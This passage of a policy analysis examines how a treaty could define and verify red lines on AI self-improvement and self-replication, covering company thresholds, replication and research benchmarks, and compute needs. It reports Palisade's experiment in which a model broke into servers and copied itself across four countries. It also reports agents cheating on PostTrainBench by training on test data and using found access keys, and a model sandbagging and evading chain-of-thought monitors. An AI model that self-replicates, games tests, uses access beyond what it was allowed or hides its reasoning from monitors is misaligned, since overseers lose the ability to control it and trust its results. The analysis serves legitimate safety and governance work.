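The article's most practical suggestion is to split the loop, so that no single system proposes a change, carries it out and judges the result. Inspectors could check this from each system's permissions, without having to judge whether a human approver was paying attention. The boundary at the fourth level is less practical because someone must define "most of the research" and measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some possible measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let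 outside evaluators monitor these from inside the company. In a treaty, all sides would have to calculate the shares the same way.

Inspectors can check a compute rule by counting chips, without reading anyone's research. The model treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 uses such limits. But compute is only an indirect sign of self-improvement. A company could automate all its research and stay below the cap, while another could exceed it with a conventional training run that people directed throughout. The cap also becomes less strict as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a run at the same cap will achieve after two years what would once have taken nine times as much compute. The Athens participants also raised this problem and thought that compute limits would have to adapt.

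A pace rule addresses the fear that AI will advance faster than institutions can adapt, and it applies however a company organises its work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks policies on dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research. But inspectors can measure pace only after the progress has happened, and a developer can keep its best model out of the measurements. Inspectors would also have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of more staff and chips. This would be harder if progress came gradually, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* predicts, through compounding improvements across models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, without a single moment of breakthrough.

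### Five cases under the four rules

The comparison below applies four rules to particular cases. The ability rule forbids models that could do the whole research loop unaided, and the activity rule forbids training loops that no person approves. The compute rule caps compute at a level high enough to spare ordinary academic work. The pace rule forbids letting AI double the rate of progress.

| Case | Ability rule | Activity rule | Compute rule | Pace rule |
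|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent writes training code and a person reviews it | Breach only if tests show the model could do the whole job alone | Allowed if the review is genuine | Allowed below the cap | Allowed unless overall progress doubles |
| A program tunes training settings automatically | Allowed; the program can do little else | Allowed if a person set the goal and the range | Allowed if all the trials together stay below the cap | Allowed; the gain is usually small |
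| A team of agents post-trains a successor after one human signature | Probable breach | Depends on what the signature covers | Probably allowed, because post-training is cheap | Breach only if the gains show in the overall trend |
| A university group's agent rewrites its own code around an open-weight model | Depends on what the agent can do and whether its code counts as part of the system | Allowed if the rule covers only training; possible breach if it covers code | Allowed | Allowed; no visible effect on the trend |
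| An agent copies its own weights to another server | Breach only if the rule also covers copying | Breach only if the rule also covers copying | Not covered; copying needs very little compute | Not covered; the copy is no more capable |

A ban on every loop that runs without human approval of each step would be too broad, because it would also ban automated tuning programs. This kind of program tries many values of a setting, such as how far each adjustment moves the model's weights, and keeps the best. Nobody approves the individual trials, but a person has decided what counts as better and how far the search may go.

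The hardest case is a team of agents working under one human signature, and companies are already close to it. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments as people directed. Whether such work complies with an activity rule depends on how specific the direction is. Agents have less freedom when a person signs off on a stated goal, a compute budget and a test of success than when the person signs off only on "improve the model". A treaty could require those details in writing, and inspectors could then compare them with the logs.

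The term "self-improving" already has a more modest meaning, as in the case of the university agent. Today's self-improving agents mostly change their prompts, tools, memory and code, as Turing Post explains, whereas recursive self-improvement would change how developers build the model itself. A rule that covered both would apply to a great deal of ordinary research that has little effect on the frontier. Limiting the rule to changes to weights would exempt that research but miss gains from better software around a model.

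Copying needs its own prohibition because a compute or pace rule would not detect it. For improvement, the cases support using an activity rule as the legal definition, since it is the only rule that depends on whether people still direct the work. Ability tests and compute counts would still help decide which laboratories to inspect. This combination is more complicated than a single red line, and it requires access that no government has yet granted to another.

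### The companies' own thresholds

The companies have gone further than governments in putting numbers on self-improvement, and CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect want governments to build a common threshold from theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, combines an ability test with a pace test. A finding on either is enough:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
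- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, and it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that achieved that in one year would have doubled its rate of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

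Anthropic has revised this definition repeatedly, according to its public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it split an earlier threshold in two. In February 2026 it acknowledged that ruling out having reached the threshold then in force had become difficult and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It rewrote the whole policy that month, and in April it clarified what "double" meant. A company may have good reasons to improve a definition as it learns more, but a treaty could hardly let each party revise a limit as that party approached it.

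*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had met its own threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But because the November 10 finding rests on a forecast, an inspector can neither confirm nor refute it by testing the current model.

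Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company recommends that developers who cross it make a strong case that their security, internal controls and models are safe, but it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. If governments made the same threshold a red line, Anthropic would, by its own account, already be past it, and they would have to demand a halt or set a higher threshold.

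The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the Critical level for self-improvement as fully automated AI research. One sign of this is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent. The other is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is a fivefold speed-up against a single year, whereas Anthropic's test is a doubling against an earlier trend. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

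*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside bodies evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks but not for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman" for this purpose, and argues that independent evaluators should decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind has a comparable document, its Frontier Safety Framework. The Global Call's organisers cite all three companies' policies as early versions of red lines, but say the definitions would need to be harmonised and strengthened. Experts, at least, can reach some agreement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that 20 people from industry, academia, civil society and policymaking reached general agreement on two thresholds and four recommendations in two days. The Athens participants were less optimistic,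 noting that AI already helps to train other AI and that the process is continuous, so any threshold will look arbitrary to someone. An arbitrary threshold can still work, as legal speed limits do, if the parties accept it and measure it in the same way. The companies have not yet agreed on a number for self-improvement, a baseline to measure it from, or who should judge whether it has been reached.

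### What counts as the "self"

Salvaggio raises a more basic objection by asking what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. It could be one set of weights, a model together with its tools, or a company's whole collection of models and agents. Where people draw the boundary affects what they think the system can do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and creating another, better one, while IST defines it as a system improving its own architecture, training process or code. An agent that rewrote its own tools could meet IST's definition without meeting Conitzer's.

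An activity rule can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving out the word "self". It might forbid any AI system from training or modifying an AI system of similar or greater ability unless a named person had approved the goal, the budget and the test of success. Inspectors would then not have to decide whether the new model was the same "self" as the old one. The Beijing scientists were already moving in this direction when they included new systems in their red line.

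The boundary problem also arises when several organisations share the work. Suppose one company's model writes training methods, a second company uses them to train a new model, and the first company buys that model to write better methods. People at each company have approved their own part without anyone approving the whole loop. A treaty could make whoever trains the new model responsible for knowing where the methods came from, but inspectors would then have to trace the methods across companies and perhaps borders.

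Salvaggio also draws on a technical paper's observation that every improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgement, which gives inspectors something definite to look for. In automated tuning, a person chooses the signal. But if a team of agents can write or change the test used to judge whether its successor is better, human sign-off at the start no longer controls much. Inspectors could ask who wrote the test, who can alter it, and whether anyone did so during the run. They would still need an agreed way to measure "similar or greater ability", which an activity rule cannot supply.

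## Testing whether a model can copy or improve itself

If a treaty forbids models that can copy or improve themselves, somebody has to test models for that ability. Evaluators build such tests in much the same way for copying and for research:

1. They choose tasks that together make up the ability, such as moving a model's weights to another computer.
2. They connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. A model by itself only produces text.
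3. They set it to work in an isolated environment and repeat each task, because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time.
4. They compare the results with a pass mark.

An inspector enforcing a ban on ability needs to know whether a model can copy itself at all, rather than how often it succeeds, because one working copy can make others. A model that succeeds in one trial out of ten, on average, will fail ten trials in a row about 35% of the time, so an inspector who ran only ten could easily clear it by mistake.

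### Early tests of copying

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had crossed the self-replication red line. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), tested Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). The team started each system in the folder that held its own code and weights, told it to replicate itself on the same machine, and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In one failed trial, the system shut down the server running its own model after identifying a possible conflict between two programs.

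OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported the lowest level of risk. But they had tested the skills that copying requires separately, whereas the Fudan team asked the model to do the whole task and used a scaffold that made it plan three steps ahead. In March 2025 the team extended the work to 32 models and found that 11 could produce a working copy (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion.

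The main criticism is that the set-up removed most of the difficulty. The model could already access its weights and an undefended computer with suitable chips. Even the follow-up defined self-replication as copying to a device that the system can already access. A model escaping from its developer would first have to rent a computer or break into one. The Fudan results show that free models could handle the installation in 2024, but not that they could reach that stage unaided.

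The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took the opposite approach in April 2025 with RepliBench, which splits replication into 20 groups of tasks under four headings: obtaining computers and money, obtaining the weights, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computers. They struggled to install themselves and stay running, which the Fudan systems had managed under easier conditions. The institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in the real world.

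Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) evaluated such results in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the second Fudan study and RepliBench conflicted. The two conflict less than they appear to, since the Fudan study tested the whole task under easy conditions and RepliBench tested harder parts separately. Neither showed a model overcoming a realistic series of obstacles. Uuk and colleagues also stopped collecting studies in August 2025, so their rating omits the most informative experiment so far.

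### Breaking in and copying in one run

That experiment came in May 2026 from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) built servers with a deliberate security flaw. An agent had to find the flaw, break in, copy a model and its scaffold onto the server, and start the copy. The run counted as a success if the copy answered queries. The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT could not copy theirs, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep private, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

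| Model | Open-weight | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | No | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | No | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | No | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | No | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
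| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | No | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Yes | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Yes | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15% and the largest Qwen model's from 19% to 7%. Leaving refusals out makes sense for a ban on ability, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. The Qwen models' refusals were also inconsistent.

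Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada and did not intervene after that. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no further defences and chips powerful enough to run the model, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips. But they did not train any model for the task or tune the scaffold, and doing either could raise the success rates. Within those limits, the experiment answers the main objection to the Fudan studies by showing that some models anyone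 can download can get into a weakly defended computer and copy themselves there without help.

All these agents were following instructions, so the results don't show whether a model would copy itself unprompted. Some evaluators test for this separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from February 2026, describes a test of self-replication under threat of termination, in which an automated process periodically scales down the services that an agent has deployed. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests. That is reassuring about the models' behaviour, but it would not help a developer show compliance with the Beijing rule.

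While these abilities improved, the companies gave them less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication among its thresholds for stricter safeguards. Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to its research categories, so a high score no longer delays a release.

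### Tests of AI research

Research ability is harder to test than copying because the evaluator needs a score that better methods would raise, not just a check for a running program. METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, consists of seven open-ended problems in AI engineering, such as making a training program run faster. METR gave them to AI agents and to 61 human experts. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

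METR also uses RE-Bench to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Air and colleagues cite METR's January 2026 finding that the length of tasks agents can complete was doubling roughly every four months, so an old RE-Bench comparison is a poor guide to current models.

A newer test, *PostTrainBench*, is closer to the case that worries treaty designers most, in which someone improves a downloaded model with very little hardware. An agent receives a small base model, which has not had the post-training that makes a model useful as an assistant. The agent has ten hours on a single H100 GPU to raise the model's score on a benchmark, such as one in mathematics or programming. It chooses its own data and methods, without starting code or other human help. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*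 page, the final score averages results across four base models and seven benchmarks, so success on one narrow task is not enough for a high score.

In *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9%, compared with 51.1% for versions post-trained by the models' own developers. On narrow goals, agents could do better than the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding agent, trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%. These scores come from agents such as Claude Opus 4.6, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. Even at full speed, one H100 performs only about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP in ten hours, less than a ten-millionth of the speculative figure for training Mythos Preview.

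Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An inspector who looked only at the final score would have credited those agents with research they had not done, so a pass is convincing only if someone has also checked how the agent achieved it.

Even if an agent passed PostTrainBench without cheating, the result would not settle whether it had crossed the Beijing red line. Agents in PostTrainBench improve models much weaker than themselves, towards goals that people have set, while the Beijing rule concerns new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The most direct test would be to let a frontier model train its own successor. That could cost as much as a frontier training run, and if the model succeeded, the evaluators would have built the kind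 of system that the rule is meant to prevent. Uuk and colleagues argue more generally that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically and still act responsibly.

Companies therefore combine test scores with judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers an internal research benchmark, measures of how fast the company is progressing, and the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. Anthropic concluded that the model "remains well below" its researchers and engineers, and METR's outside tests were consistent with this. The conclusion may well be right, but "well below" is not a defined threshold, and a foreign inspector could not repeat the comparison without access to Anthropic's staff and internal data.

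### Why a failed test proves little

Whether a model complies with a ban on ability depends on what it could do under any conditions. One sound demonstration shows that a model has the ability, even if it later fails, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that prompt, scaffold, time limit and amount of computing power.

GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 runs where it did not refuse. If the runs were independent, an inspector could be 95% confident that its true success rate in that set-up was below about 3.5%. More runs with no working copies would lower that limit, but it would still apply only to that set-up.

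Small changes to a model's setup can greatly affect its test results. On a standard software-engineering benchmark, the UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal one. In the Palisade experiment, some runs failed after the break-in because a transfer took too long or the agent ran out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Air and colleagues did not regard these as limits on the models' capabilities. An evaluator with a fixed budget may record a failure where someone determined to make the model succeed would try to fix the problem.

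Further training can reveal more of what a model can do. The UK institute acknowledges that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, because it often cannot fine-tune companies' models (train them further for a particular task), does not give them the maximum computing power, and does not always build a special scaffold. An inspectorate with access to the models' weights and a large budget could do better, but it could not try every form of training.

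Models may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could do this without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. Those monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models that do not depend on reading their reasoning.

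There is little evidence that models sandbag unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. It also tried detectors that use a model's internal activity instead of its text. These worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger one with a more complex task. The institute suspects that its detectors sometimes confuse sandbagging with mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks. A government that wanted its model to pass inspection could also train it to underperform, so an inspector has to consider sandbagging even if no model does it unprompted.

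No existing method gives an upper bound on what a model can do. This is a serious problem for IDAIS's Beijing proposal, which places the burden of proof on developers. A developer can show that skilled people tried hard to make the model succeed and failed, and it can leave a safety margin by treating partial success as a warning. Such evidence may be enough to decide whether to release a model, but it falls well short of a guarantee.

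### When the model has already been downloaded

A test result applies only to the version of the model tested and the software used with it. If the developer keeps the weights private, inspectors can repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or the software. They cannot do this with a downloaded model, because anyone who has a copy can retrain it or improve the software around it without telling the inspectors. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring.

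The most useful time to test an open-weight model is before its release, and evaluators should assume that users will modify it. Evaluators could remove the model's refusals, train it for the prohibited task and give it the best scaffold they can build. Companies already do some of this. Anthropic has "helpful-only" versions of its models without safeguards, and it lets outside evaluators test versions with or without the training to refuse harmful requests. To verify a ban on ability, inspectors would need at least that much access, as well as permission to retrain the model.

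This advice comes too late for copying, because three of the four open-weight models in the Palisade experiment passed. The smaller two of those three ran on a single chip that Air and colleagues could rent for one or two dollars an hour. Read literally, the Beijing rule already prohibits files that people may hold on any number of private computers. A treaty could raise the pass mark, for instance by counting only models that can get into well-defended systems, but it might have to raise it again as open models improved. It could also apply the rule only to new models, which would at least stop the most capable models from spreading. Neither change would affect what people do with the models they already have.

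The usual reply is that the rule should restrict conduct, as the activity rule does, whatever a model's test scores. It could also make it an offence to have a model copy itself onto other people's machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such limits on research. Scher expects a ban on frontier research to cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

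A conduct rule would let universities and safety researchers keep using capable models, but inspectors would have to find out what people are doing with them. Scher points out that AI systems doing research would be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models running on consumer hardware. Copies that spread beyond their operator's control may also have no owner left to obey the rule. A treaty could hold the person who started the first copy responsible, if investigators could trace the later copies back to that person.

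## How much computing power a violation needs

The fewer chips a violation takes, the harder it is to find. Scher knows of no method that would reliably locate every cluster of eight H100s in the world. A treaty therefore depends on whether self-improvement needs only modest compute, as some people claim. The answer differs with the kind of work. Changing the software around a model requires no training. The compute needed to post-train a model, discover a better training method, or train a new frontier model ranges over a factor of more than ten million.

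### Changing the software around a model

Improving a model's scaffold takes less compute than any other way of getting more out of the model. It requires only the inference needed to run the model, yet the gains can be large. In *PostTrainBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own coding scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Beijing institutions, presents a new scaffold for the same benchmark. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 39.0% with it, up from 31.7% in a standard coding scaffold. The best general-purpose agent in the comparison, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 36.2%.

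People designed those scaffolds, but AI systems can design them too. *PostTrainBench* cites the Darwin Gödel Machine as a demonstration of recursive self-improvement in coding agents. Inspectors would struggle to check a rule against this kind of self-improvement, because an agent rewriting its own tools uses chips much as an agent doing ordinary programming does. The model's weights stay the same, though, so a better scaffold mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

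### Post-training on one chip

Post-training changes a model's weights, and agents can now do some of it on very little hardware. A ten-hour PostTrainBench run uses a single H100, which costs at most about $30 to rent. In one run, the fees for using Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent were $4.62. Agents raised the average score of the models they trained from 7.5% to between 10% and 12% in the first hour. Models trained by Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, while those trained by GPT-5.1 Codex Max were still improving at ten.

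Some of this progress is easy. Untrained models often give correct answers in the wrong format, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt raises their average score to 18.1%. The benchmark's designers expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions. They thought agents would need harder methods to approach the 51.1% scored by the developers' own versions. Eight months later, TrainExplorer reached 39.0%, well above the 30% they expected to be fairly easy.

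TrainExplorer's designers think agents level off because they settle on one approach and then only adjust it. Their system starts with a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent proposes a change to a single component, another builds it, and a third examines the result. When tested on a 30-question mathematics competition, two rival systems stopped improving after five hours, while TrainExplorer went from four correct answers to ten between the fifth hour and the tenth. The test is too short to measure the gain precisely, but the result weakens the argument that agents with one chip soon run out of useful things to try.

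Agents also kept improving their results in a longer experiment on safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce faults such as deception in open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a successor to the H100. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a team working for the full 48 hours would have cost less than $1,000 in fees. Scores rose steadily for all ten faults, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had suggested methods, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Unlike the agents, however, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

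Most of these agents trained models much weaker than themselves. Chen and colleagues came closer to self-improvement when they used Claude Sonnet 5 to post-train an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. They did not test whether it had become better at research.

The single-chip figures also leave out the chips that run the agent. Claude and GPT agents run on their developers' servers, where the developers could in principle notice what a customer is doing. To avoid being noticed, a violator would also need private chips to run an open-weight agent, which might need more chips than the training does.

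Post-training can take a lot of compute. According to *PostTrainBench*, developers' own post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, or weeks on eight H100s. Developers are also spending more compute on reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that rewards correct answers, and they publish little about how much their largest models need.

### Discovering a better method

The best evidence that discovering algorithmic innovations can take little compute comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3 for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Both were leading open-weight models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail.

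For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it and noted the capacity of the hardware. The experiments that produced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, used a total of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip. A single H100 at full speed could perform the same amount of computation in 11 hours.

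Barnett found that limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would limiting them to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors did not need a full training run to show that they worked. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he expected American export controls on chips to do little to slow it in rival countries.

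The two caps restrict different work, though. Developing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips, took almost no operations but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. By the figures in Barnett's table, caps of 10^21 FLOP and eight H100s together would have allowed only 11 or 12 of the 36 innovations.

The "about half" figure is also an average over a decade in which research came to use much more computing power. All eight innovations from 2024 used more than 10^21 FLOP, and seven of them used more than 6 × 10^22. Barnett has no hardware figure for any of the eight, or for five of the older ones, so the estimate for the hardware cap rests on 23 mostly older innovations. But a hardware cap limits only how fast people can work. Eight H100s running at full speed for a year would perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than all but one of the 2024 innovations used. Real chips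 run well below full speed, so a group might need two or three years for the innovations that take more computing power.

Excluding nine innovations that took almost no operations, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so cheaper chips do not explain the trend. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, and they would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025. But the trend reflects what researchers used when they had plenty of chips. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

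In other ways, Barnett's figures are too low. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and he did not count the earlier research that an innovation built on or most of the later work that tested it at scale. The uncounted compute may be very large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, while the other 90% went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A single discovery can take little compute even though a frontier company's whole research programme uses more than training its products does.

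Barnett also left out post-training methods and anything closed companies kept secret. He thinks post-training innovations may need much less compute to develop, at least for now, so including them could make a small group look more capable.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

A method may take little computing power to find and still be of little use to someone with few chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that the methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. At that scale, all the improvements they tested together made training less than ten times more efficient.

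They attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that become more valuable as compute increases. The first was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolate this saving to a factor of 352 at 2023 levels of compute. The second change, known as Chinchilla scaling, was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which gave a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes give a factor of about 1,300, out of a total gain of 3,360 that the team could account for. Because such gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and by that measure the two changes make up 88% of the total.

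The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The team also stopped at 2023, so it missed recent progress in reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 estimate, used data on published models and found little sign that new methods had changed how performance grows with compute. If that is right, small experiments predict the results for large models better than Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

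A small covert group would have needed far less compute to discover the Transformer than to discover Chinchilla scaling. Eight old chips were enough to discover the Transformer, although its full value appeared only when companies trained much larger models. The Chinchilla work, which studied how to balance model size against training data, took about 10^23 FLOP. Earlier researchers had got that balance wrong, partly because the models they tested were too small. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute make good methods harder to discover as well as to use, because a method that matters at scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

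Conversely, Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more optimistic about using small models to improve a model's design, provided that researchers tune them carefully and use judgement. But it also acknowledges that such experiments have limited ability to predict large-scale results. A group with eight H100s could therefore build up a long list of promising methods without knowing which would improve a frontier model.

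### Could more AI researchers make up for fewer chips?

A shortage of chips matters less if good researchers can work around it, for instance by designing better experiments and running them on smaller models. Skeptics reply that ideas eventually need tests that use a lot of compute, however clever the people or machines proposing them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, extra research labour can keep raising output while compute stays fixed, but if it is below one, the fixed compute eventually limits output. Cotra's estimate that labour at Anthropic had in effect increased tenfold relied on an elasticity of exactly one.

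Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how the ratio of compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, since those experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. This gave an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

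Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The more recent estimate for the same company and year is nine times training compute. The two figures may define research differently, but a 27-fold gap shows how poor the public data are. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They propose that companies randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute different teams get. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute.

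Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. A covert laboratory that could not buy more chips would be in roughly that position. Three effects have to multiply to more than one:

1. How much extra research effort improves methods, which they put at about 1.
2. How much better methods raise a model's capability, about 6.5 on the scale they use.
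3. How much a more capable model adds to research effort.

The third must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their rough estimate is 9%, and it has been rising. The estimate comes from companies with enormous amounts of compute for experiments, so a small laboratory would probably do worse.

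*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Its model deliberately leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so it does not settle the dispute about chips. It does account for the chips needed to run AI researchers. Even if their labour can replace experiments, a group with eight H100s has to divide them between AI researchers and experiments.

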